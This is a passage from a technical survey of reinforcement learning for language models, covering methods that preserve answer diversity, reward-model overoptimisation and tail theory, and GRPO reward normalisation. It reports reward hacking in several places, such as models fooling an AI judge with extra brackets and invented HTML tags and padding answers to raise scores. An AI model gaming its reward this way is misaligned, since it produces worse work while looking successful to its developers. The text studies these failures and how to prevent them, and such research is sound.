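Another approach is to change the rewards so that the best policy is itself varied. GX-Chen and colleagues call their version mode-anchored reward augmentation. For each batch of answers, the developer sets a threshold τ above which an answer counts as good. Among the good answers, the algorithm picks the one the reference policy finds most likely, z, as the anchor. Answers below the threshold keep their rewards, and every good answer y gets a new one:

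R̄(y) = R(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Training then continues as usual. The second term raises the reward of a good answer that is unlikely under the reference policy, by exactly the amount needed to cancel its disadvantage. Putting R̄ into the formula for the best policy gives every good answer the same weight, π_ref(z) · exp(R(z)/β). For example, if one correct answer is nine times as likely as another under the reference policy and β is 0.1, the rarer answer gets a reward of 1.22 instead of 1, and the two become equally likely.

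On the task of printing 1 or 2, many runs with this change produced both numbers about equally often, and they still learned the format. The results on open-ended writing are harder to read. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, then sampled ten answers to each of a set of test prompts. A different reward model judged quality, and three measures judged variety:

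| | Quality | Word sequences | Embeddings | Distinct classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (a similar algorithm) | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Mode-anchored, usual penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Mode-anchored, reversed penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The measures conflict on whether ordinary training reduced variety. GRPO's answers shared fewer word sequences than the untrained model's, which suggests more variety, but their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) moved closer together, which suggests less. The last column estimates how many of the ten answers differ in substance, and it hardly changed. Its standard error is about 0.25, so the gain from the mode-anchored version with the usual penalty is also too small to be sure of. The version with the reversed penalty did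 better, but its embeddings were no more spread out than GRPO's.

The mode-anchored method brought small gains in drug design. On one task it found 6,834 high-reward molecules, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, but fewer that were clearly different from one another (59 against 67). On the harder task, with a stricter threshold, it found 1,235 molecules and REINVENT found 1,098. However, with sigma set to 256, REINVENT found 1,488, more than the mode-anchored method found at any of the three settings tested.

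The method assumes that every answer above the threshold is good. In the worked example from the previous section, good answers have a reward of 2, and rare flawed ones have an undeserved 6. Suppose there is one answer of each kind and the threshold is 2. The good answer becomes the anchor, and the method makes the flawed one just as likely. This reduces the flawed answer's share from 96% to 46% at β = 0.5, but raises it from 20% to 31% at β = 1, because the method removes the penalty that had limited it.

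### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues instead try to cancel the advantage that common answers have during training. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by how often the model produces that outcome:

r̃(o) = r(o) / max(p̂(o), ε)

Here p̂(o) is the outcome's share of the current group of answers, and ε is a floor that keeps rare outcomes from getting very large rewards. In a group of 16, suppose 8 answers are wrong, 6 give one correct solution and 2 give another. With a low floor, the common solution's reward becomes 1/0.375, or 2.7, and the rare one's becomes 1/0.125, or 8. Both are above the group average of 2, so training reinforces both solutions, but it reinforces each copy of the rare one much more strongly. GRPO then runs as before.

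In the idealised model, training now settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so the reward scale no longer affects the final mixture. Rewards of 1 and 0.9 lead to shares of 53% and 47%, and doubling both rewards leaves those shares unchanged. The offset still matters, because adding 10 to both rewards makes the shares almost equal. The rule also doesn't work for negative rewards. It therefore suits a program that awards 0 or 1, but not a typical reward model, whose offset is arbitrary. Proportionality also doesn't protect against errors in the reward. In the worked example, rewards of 0, 2 and 6 would give the flawed answer 75% of the probability at any scale.

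On HypoSpace, a benchmark that asks for as many valid hypotheses as possible, the method raised the share of valid hypotheses that the trained model found from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% on logical rules. The results depend heavily on the settings, and the 44% on causal graphs was the best of the 15 combinations tested. With groups of 4 answers, the causal-graph figure was 18%, barely above ordinary GRPO. With a floor of 0.2, it was 44% for groups of 16, 26% for groups of 32 and 42% for groups of 64.

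In drug design, Sinha and colleagues report that their method found 1,580 molecules above the stricter threshold, while REINVENT found 418. But in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, REINVENT found 1,614 on a task with the same name and budget. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but at least part of the reported gain could come from a weak baseline.

The method needs a program that can tell when two outcomes are the same, and it does not work directly with algorithms that rely on a critic, such as PPO. ModeBench provides some separate evidence on the general idea. In it, d'Aliberti and colleagues tested GAPO, an earlier method that also reweights correct answers by how often they appear in a group. GAPO raised pairwise diversity by 0.225 on average, but almost 90% of that gain came from two of the five kinds of problem.

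### Density-aware scaling

Two essays or images are almost never identical, so counting repeats is useless for them. Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, count near neighbours instead. An encoder turns each output into a point y_i, and the algorithm measures how crowded its neighbourhood is:

ρ_i = Σ_j exp(−‖y_i − y_j‖² / 2h²)

The sum runs over all the outputs in the group, including output i itself, so ρ_i is at least 1. The algorithm divides each reward by ρ_i before GRPO computes the advantages. The width h sets how close two outputs must be to count as neighbours. If h is tiny, no output has neighbours and the rewards stay the same. If h is huge, every output has the same ρ_i, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the change. The method works only at widths in between, and only if distances between outputs reflect differences people care about.

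Shekhawat and colleagues tested the scaled version on a navigation task with four equally good destinations. With GRPO, every run went to the same destination, while with the scaled version between 24% and 26% went to each. The scaled version's average reward was lower, at 4.59 against 6.96, because its runs covered the whole spread of rewarded positions around each destination, while GRPO's stayed near a peak. They also trained language models to rewrite prompts for an image generator, and report more varied images and prompts that still matched the original request well.

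All three remedies adjust the rewards of answers that the model has just written, so they cannot help an answer that has stopped appearing. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 answers. d'Aliberti and colleagues instead store one example of each correct solution the model finds and keep training on all of them equally. With the half-billion-parameter model, this raised average pairwise diversity on ModeBench from 0.004 to 0.372, and accuracy rose as well. This method can only preserve solutions that the model has found at least once, and it needs a program that can tell different solutions apart.

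## When does stronger pressure from the reward become reward hacking?

Stronger pressure from the reward becomes reward hacking once the answers with higher proxy reward, among those the model is then writing, no longer tend to be better. The proxy reward is r = V + X, where V is an answer's true quality and X is the reward model's error. Doubling it gives 2V + 2X, which keeps the relative sizes of quality and error the same but pushes the model further towards the highest-scoring answers. Whether that helps depends on whether those answers score highly because of V or because of X.

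For the best policy π*, the turning point has an exact formula. Differentiating with respect to the reward strength, 1/β, gives

dE[V] / d(1/β) = Cov(V, r) = Var(V) + Cov(V, X)

where the averages run over the answers π* gives at the current β. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Var(V) can't be negative, so more pressure lowers true quality only if the reward model overrates bad answers strongly enough for the last term to outweigh it. In the three-answer example, that happens just below β = 1.

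Errors that are independent of quality never make true quality fall as the pressure increases. The tilt splits into two factors, exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), which act on quality and error separately, so true quality rises exactly as it would with a perfect reward model. The error only adds drift that doesn't improve quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI, works out the case where both parts follow a normal distribution. True quality then accounts for a share Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) of any gain in proxy reward, or half the gain if the variances are equal. Under these assumptions true quality never falls, but it did fall in the study's experiments.

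### The founding experiment

Human judgements were too expensive to collect throughout training, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" model and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and tracked the gold score.

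The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold score, R, then followed two simple curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The paper writes α and β for the coefficients a and b, but this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, a measures how much true quality improves with drift, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). The whole gain is gone when d reaches 2.7 times its value at the peak, which is 7.4 times the KL divergence. On the best-of-n curve, the gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

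Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The gold score began to fall later when the proxy was larger. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed with the proxy's size, while b shrank smoothly. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than a smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

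A KL penalty acted like early stopping in these runs. It also let the policy reach a higher proxy score at the same drift, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs. Those runs produced the well-known curves, where more pressure means more training and not a larger reward scale. Rescaling the proxy would have made little difference, because there was no penalty and Adam cancels any constant multiplier.

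The design measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. A real gold standard, such as a panel of human labellers, also has errors that a policy can exploit. Gao and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on overoptimisation.

### Later tests of the curves

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a drift of K nats, the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

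√min(log M, K)

The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Once the drift exceeds roughly log M, the policy can no longer learn from the data which answers deserve more probability. A developer should therefore let the drift grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 about doubles that logarithm, so 500 times the data justifies only about twice the drift.

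To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold score. Curves that grew with M or its square root explained far less, but a plain logarithm did almost as well. The researchers enlarged the datasets by adding prompts, from 2 in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts. They also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, without training a policy.

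The rise and fall can occur without a separate reward model. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports similar damage at high drift in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. It can also occur when the reward model makes a choice instead of outputting a number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models with judges that pick the better of two stories. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, then rated the policies on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a rating. With one judge that reasoned before choosing, the policy climbed to 803 and then dropped to 501, which was lower than the final 542 of a policy trained with an untrained version of that judge.

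Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once produced the better policy at its peak. Accuracy on a fixed set is an average over ordinary stories, while optimisation pushes the policy towards unusual stories that the judge gets wrong. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold judge answers at once, so it may have similar preferences to the judges that did better. A smaller follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

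### Light and heavy tails

Normally distributed, independent errors cannot explain why true quality falls, so the real errors must be non-normal or not independent. Much of the theory is about non-normal errors, particularly the tail of their distribution, which describes how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

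*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward is heavy-tailed. For any such reward, there are policies with an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference policy as small as you like.

The proof builds such a policy. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of answers scoring above t to 10/t. This adds about 10 points or more to the average reward, however large t is. The drift it costs is roughly

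(10/t) · log( (10/t) / P(r > t) )

Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, which is a heavy tail. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model is then about 0.15 nats at a reward threshold of t = 1,000 and 0.0003 nats at t = 1,000,000. If the chance is e^(−x) instead, which is a light tail, the divergence is about 10 nats at both thresholds. With a heavy tail, the policy can therefore write ordinary answers nearly all the time and get its reward from very rare, vastly overrated ones. If true quality is itself light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change it, so the model ends up no better than it started.

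Changing β or the reward scale does not solve this problem. The formula for π* divides by Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, and for a heavy-tailed reward Z is infinite at every β. Dividing the reward by any positive constant leaves its tail heavy. However, the theorem does not show that training will find these policies. Kwa and colleagues point out that they are only one family among many with high reward, and think it more likely that reward and drift would both keep growing.

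They prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of quality. True quality then grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that it has no ceiling. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case close to the weak form. When a model answering questions about charts was rewarded only for the format of its answers, its reward rose 4.7-fold and its accuracy 1.1-fold.

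Independence is the less secure of the two assumptions. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large random errors on middling ones. An extremely high score then almost always comes from a large error on a middling answer, so selecting harder for reward ends up favoring middling answers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and still finds that heavy-tailed error does harm while light-tailed error is benign. The counterexample shows that light-tailed error is not benign under every kind of dependence.

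### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The reward models that researchers have tested appear to have light tails on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues examined Starling 7B-alpha and a reward model built on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on random tokens. Only Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

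The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate, because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using that sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 points and add more than 13 nats of drift. Strictly speaking, no reward model with a limited input length can have a heavy tail, because it has only finitely many possible scores. The practical question is whether a policy can reach scores high enough to matter.

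Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained a small model with GRPO to find token patterns that a Skywork reward model overrates. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has. The Skywork reward kept rising, while the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. The set-up made the attack easier because the Skywork model scored the response tokens without the prompt. Still, the result suggests that a reward with a light tail on ordinary text may not have one on text written by an optimised policy.

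Zhang and colleagues also made tails heavier on purpose by raising the size of each reward to a power κ while keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. With κ = 8, scores of 1.5 and 2 become about 26 and 256. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the gold score rose and then collapsed for the heavier-tailed rewards. But this transformation also makes high scores far larger relative to β, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a heavier tail from that of a larger reward scale.

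Their remedy replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen by a large factor:

D_α = 1/(α − 1) · log E[ (π(y)/π_ref(y))^(α−1) ]

The average is over the trained policy's answers, and α is greater than 1. As α approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary KL divergence. With α = 2 and a fixed limit on the divergence, the best policy drops answers whose reward is below some threshold and multiplies the reference probability of each remaining answer by the amount its reward exceeds the threshold. This multiplier grows linearly with reward, whereas with the KL divergence it would grow exponentially. In the experiments, gold scores were much steadier for every α from 2 to 10. This may be partly because the penalty was stronger, since the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence and β stayed at 1.

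On this evidence, heavy tails probably do not explain Gao and colleagues' results. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the cause is dependence between error and quality, meaning that the features that earn an undeserved score, such as padding, also make the answer worse. They add that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

### How much reward a given drift can buy

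With light tails, π* exists, and its formula fixes how much reward any amount of drift can buy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact amount. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

Average both sides over π*, then over the reference policy, and subtract. The term with Z cancels, which leaves

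gain in reward = β · ( KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*) )

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. In the three-answer example at β = 1, these are 1.20 and 0.51 nats, and the proxy reward rises by their sum, 1.71.

Earlier work had found that reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and had proved this to be an upper bound for rewards with light enough tails. This square-root rule is exact when the reference policy's rewards follow a normal distribution, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe their result as disproving it. If the standard deviation of those rewards is s, both divergences equal s²/(2β²) and the gain in reward is s²/β, or s · √(2 · KL), so halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the divergence. For other distributions, the gain this formula predicts can be too high or too low. If a program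 awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference policy is right half the time, then always being right requires a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. The formula predicts a gain of 0.59, but the real gain is 0.5. If the reference policy is right only 1% of the time, always being right requires 4.6 nats, and the formula predicts a gain of 0.30 when the real gain is 0.99. The proven upper bound still holds in this second case because it replaces s with a constant that can be larger than the standard deviation.

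So far this describes only the reward being optimised. A second theorem covers true quality:

gain in true quality = Cov( V, exp(r/β)/Z )

Here the covariance is over the reference policy's answers, so a developer with a trusted measure of quality could estimate the effect of a given β before training. About a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough. But the estimate converges more slowly at small β, where hacking is most likely, and a thousand samples will often miss a flawed answer rarer than one in a thousand.

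The damage from errors also depends on β. Training on the proxy instead of the gold reward multiplies each answer's probability by exp(X/β), up to a common factor, where X is the proxy's error on that answer. An error of one point contributes a factor of 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. The loss of true quality stops growing once the model writes only the most overrated answers.

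Monteiro Paes and colleagues also bound this loss by a constant times the root-mean-square error over the reference policy's answers. This error can be small even when some answers are badly overrated. In the three-answer example, the flawed answers are overrated by 6 points, but they are so rare that the root-mean-square error is only 0.19. The constant depends on β, and at low β it has to be very large for the bound to hold. The same bound implies that averaging n reward models shrinks the loss in proportion to 1/√n, assuming their errors cancel out on average. Averaging would not remove an error that all the models share, such as overrating long answers.

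On a summarisation task and a safety task, PPO and GRPO gained only a fraction of the reward theoretically possible at their KL divergence, even with the best settings from an extensive search, while best-of-n came close to the limit. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve true quality and to ruin it. The same KL divergence can therefore correspond to very different amounts of hacking, depending on the method.

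### Flat optima

A KL penalty treats all drift alike, whether or not the reward model is still accurate where the policy is heading. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to steer the policy towards places where it is accurate. Their idea is that hacks tend to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer, such as an odd bit of formatting, changes its score a great deal. Their objective is

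E[r] − γ · ‖∇E[r]‖²

where ∇E[r] is the gradient of the average reward with respect to the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The argument is that penalising the gradient favours flat optima, where small changes to the parameters barely alter the reward. Similar answers from the policy then seldom get very different rewards. If true quality changes smoothly between similar answers, any large gap in reward between them must be an error, so fewer such gaps mean a more accurate reward model. The proof assumes continuous answers with normally distributed noise, an assumption that text does not meet.

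In practice, the method computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, where generating the answers took 7.4 seconds. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a tuned KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models:

| Task and reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
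|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, reward model (win rate) | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| School mathematics, AI judge (accuracy) | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| School mathematics, exact check (accuracy) | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

Hacking was clearest when an AI judge provided the reward. Without a penalty, models learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began, so a rise may serve as a warning sign.

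Resetting the reference policy is equivalent in theory to lowering β, but in the summarisation experiments no fixed β tested matched the resets. Resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage of resets to long stages, which give the policy time to settle into a flat region before the next reset. Resets made no difference for the larger Qwen model on the same task.

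Doubling every reward doubles the gradient and so quadruples the gradient penalty, which makes that penalty twice as strong relative to the reward. A KL penalty becomes half as strong relative to the reward. A developer who doubles the reward scale would therefore need to halve the gradient penalty's coefficient γ and double the KL penalty's coefficient β to keep the same balance.

Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour an optimum that is flat but wrong, although they did not see this happen. Reward models' tendency to score long answers higher might create such an optimum. If each added sentence raises the score slightly, similar answers get similar scores, and a penalty on sharp peaks would probably do little to stop the language model from padding its answers.

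## What do reward normalisation and group-relative advantages change?

Reward normalisation removes the overall scale of the reward from training, and GRPO removes it separately for each prompt. GRPO therefore keeps how the answers to a prompt compare with one another but discards the absolute size of the differences in their rewards. As a result, a trivial difference can produce as large an update as a big one, and the same KL coefficient restrains the model more on some prompts than on others.

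Developers normalise rewards mainly to keep training stable when the scale of the scores varies, although some have also tried it as a defence against reward hacking.

### Three ways to normalise

Running normalisation keeps an estimate of the standard deviation of all the scores so far and divides each new score by it. This would put the three reward models of Huang and colleagues on the same scale. It also changes the strength of the KL penalty. If s is the standard deviation, then

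r/s − β · KL = (1/s) · (r − β · s · KL)

so in units of the original reward, the KL coefficient is β · s. With β = 0.05 and s = 1.5, it is 0.075. If the model's answers later come to score more alike and s falls to 0.5, the coefficient falls to 0.025. The penalty is then a third as strong, although nobody has changed a setting.

Whitening a batch means subtracting the batch's average score from every score and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. All prompts in the batch share the same divisor, so a prompt whose answers get widely different scores still influences training more than one whose answers score nearly the same. Subtracting the batch average does not correct for difficulty, because a poor answer to an easy prompt can still score above that average. Training therefore also needs a baseline for each prompt, such as PPO's critic.

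GRPO gets both the baseline and the divisor from the answers to a single prompt:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / s

Dr. GRPO, the variant mentioned earlier, subtracts the mean but does not divide.

| Method | Divides rewards by | KL coefficient in original units |
|---|---|---|
| Running normalisation | Their spread over training so far | β · s, the same for all prompts |
| Batch whitening | Their spread in the current batch | β · s, the same for all prompts in the batch |
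| GRPO | Their spread among one prompt's answers | β · s, different for each prompt |
| Dr. GRPO | Nothing | β |

The last column applies to code that divides the reward before applying the penalty. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward first, so whitening the advantages afterwards doesn't change the balance between reward and penalty. In GRPO, the penalty is a separate term in the loss, so the division affects only the reward.

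Subtracting the group's mean reward is harmless by comparison. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for a group of G answers, the resulting advantage is (G − 1)/G times the one used by RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. RLOO's advantage is unbiased, and the constant factor acts only as a slightly lower learning rate.

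### What GRPO's division erases

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a prompt, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their standard deviation is 0.33, so the best answer gets an advantage of +1.53 and the worst gets −1.53. If the rewards were spread evenly from 0 to 0.01 instead, the standard deviation would be 0.0033 and the eight advantages would be the same. At β = 0.05, the KL coefficient in the original reward units is about 0.016 in the first case and 0.00016 in the second. The penalty is therefore a hundred times weaker when the answers' rewards barely differ.

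In practice, code adds a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, a spread of 0.01 gives almost the same advantages as a spread of 1. The constant has a large effect only when the rewards are spread over about 0.0001, where it cuts the advantages by three-quarters.

Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation could make it easier for a model to learn a hack, because a tiny lead in reward can become a large advantage. If seven answers score 2.00 and one padded answer scores 2.01, the padded answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the padded answer led by ten points. In a group of two, the higher-scoring answer always gets +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the gap between them.

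With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages depend only on how many answers are right. If seven are right and one is wrong, each right answer gets +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65, so training pushes the wrong answer down seven times as hard as it pushes each right one up. In a group split four and four, the advantages are +1 and −1. (These figures divide by the number of answers when computing the variance. Dividing by one less makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller.)

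### Which prompts count for more

Let p be the chance that the model answers a prompt correctly. Without the division, the expected update follows the gradient of p, apart from a constant factor. In a large group of right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so with the division the update follows

∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇(2 · arcsin √p)

The two sides are equal because the derivative of 2 · arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1−p)). Without a penalty, GRPO therefore maximises the average of 2 · arcsin √p over the prompts, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average of p.

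The weight 1/√(p(1−p)) is 2 when the model is right half the time, 4.6 when it is right 5% or 95% of the time, and 10 when it is right 1% or 99% of the time. Raising the success rate on one prompt from 1% to 2% increases GRPO's objective about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51% on another. Dr. GRPO removes this "question-level difficulty bias" by not dividing by the standard deviation. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, so the weights matter when improving on one prompt makes the model worse on another, or when training stops before the model has learned everything it could.

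A prompt with a larger weight does not necessarily produce a larger update. Bay and Yearick consider a simple model with one adjustable number per prompt, the log-odds of a correct answer. If p is the prompt's success rate, the expected update is √(p(1−p)) under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and p(1−p) under Dr. GRPO, which does not. A prompt with a 5% success rate therefore produces an update 44% as large as one with a 50% success rate under GRPO, and 19% as large under Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, the update is largest for prompts the model solves about half the time.

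Bay and Yearick applied these formulas to Big-Math, a set of about 215,000 mathematics problems, each with the results of 64 attempts by a Llama model. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. These figures assume very large groups. In a group of eight, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets eight wrong answers about two-thirds of the time, and all the advantages are then zero with or without the division. In a simulation with groups of eight, the division raised the share from these extreme problems only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

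The simulation trained 6,000 models, each with a single parameter, for 150 steps. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. Part of that gap may come from faster learning, because the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. In a real language model, the Adam optimiser would mostly cancel this increase.

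Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that group-relative training gives correct answers to hard prompts too little credit, which looks like the opposite complaint. Suppose again that the model is right 5% of the time. A correct answer's reward is then 0.95 above the model's average. But if a group of eight contains a correct answer, the group's average is at least 0.125, so the measured advantage is at most 0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation does not correct this. The advantage would then be 4.36 if it were calculated from the true success rate, but it cannot exceed 2.65 in a group of eight.

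The two complaints are compatible because they judge GRPO by different standards. GRPO gives hard prompts more weight than maximising the average success rate would, but it gives their correct answers less credit than its own formula would with a perfect estimate of p. Yang and colleagues adjust the weights using an estimate of difficulty based partly on earlier batches, and report better results on five mathematics benchmarks.

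### How the division weakens the KL penalty

When a group of eight has both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation of its rewards is between 0.33 and 0.5. GRPO divides the advantages by this number, which makes the KL penalty two to three times weaker relative to the reward. This can have a large effect, because the best policy depends exponentially on β. At β = 0.3, a model that starts out right 1% of the time can reach only 22% without the division, as calculated earlier. With the division and groups of eight, the reward outweighs an ordinary KL penalty until the model is right about 98% of the time. Similarly, if 1% of the model's answers start out using a trick that fools the checker, a penalty that would have kept the trick to a minority of answers may no longer be strong enough.

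When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, only the KL penalty changes the model. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a model on problems it could not solve. Every reward was zero, so the reward term in the loss was also zero, but the KL penalty kept changing the model, and its shortest answers became much shorter. Removing the division by the standard deviation would not have helped, because subtracting the mean already makes these advantages zero.

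### Amplified noise

A reward model's scores contain noise as well as information about quality. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, point out that dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards amplifies this noise when the answers are about equally good. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3. On a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of 2, the division reduces the noise to 0.15. On a prompt where true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.1, it increases the noise to 0.95, and noise makes up 90% of the variance in the advantages. Without the division, the noise would be equally large on both prompts.

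They tested the division by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts, with a reward model judging quality and eight answers per prompt. Some runs multiplied the quality score by a measure of how different an answer was from the others in its group, in either wording or meaning. GPT-4o judged the first two columns below, and the last column counts how many of the trained model's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning:

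| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval win rate (adjusted for length) | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

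Dropping the division improved quality in five of the six comparisons and variety in all three. The Arena-Hard figures have margins of error of about 3 to 4 points, so the AlpacaEval gains and the larger gains in variety are more convincing. For ordinary GRPO, the gain in variety was tiny. The untrained model gave 5.28 distinct answers, compared with 2.08 after training with the division and 2.28 after training without it. The division therefore explains little of the ordinary loss of variety, but it can undo much of the benefit of a reward designed to prevent that loss. The experiment did not vary the amount of noise, so it supports but does not prove the noise explanation.

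*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence from experiments on agents. It trained small models on tasks that take several steps, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Prompts were ranked by how much rewards varied among answers to the same prompt, and a separate model was trained on each quarter of the ranking. From the most varied quarter to the least, the models' success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. Models evidently learn little from prompts whose answers earn similar rewards, and GRPO amplifies these prompts when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

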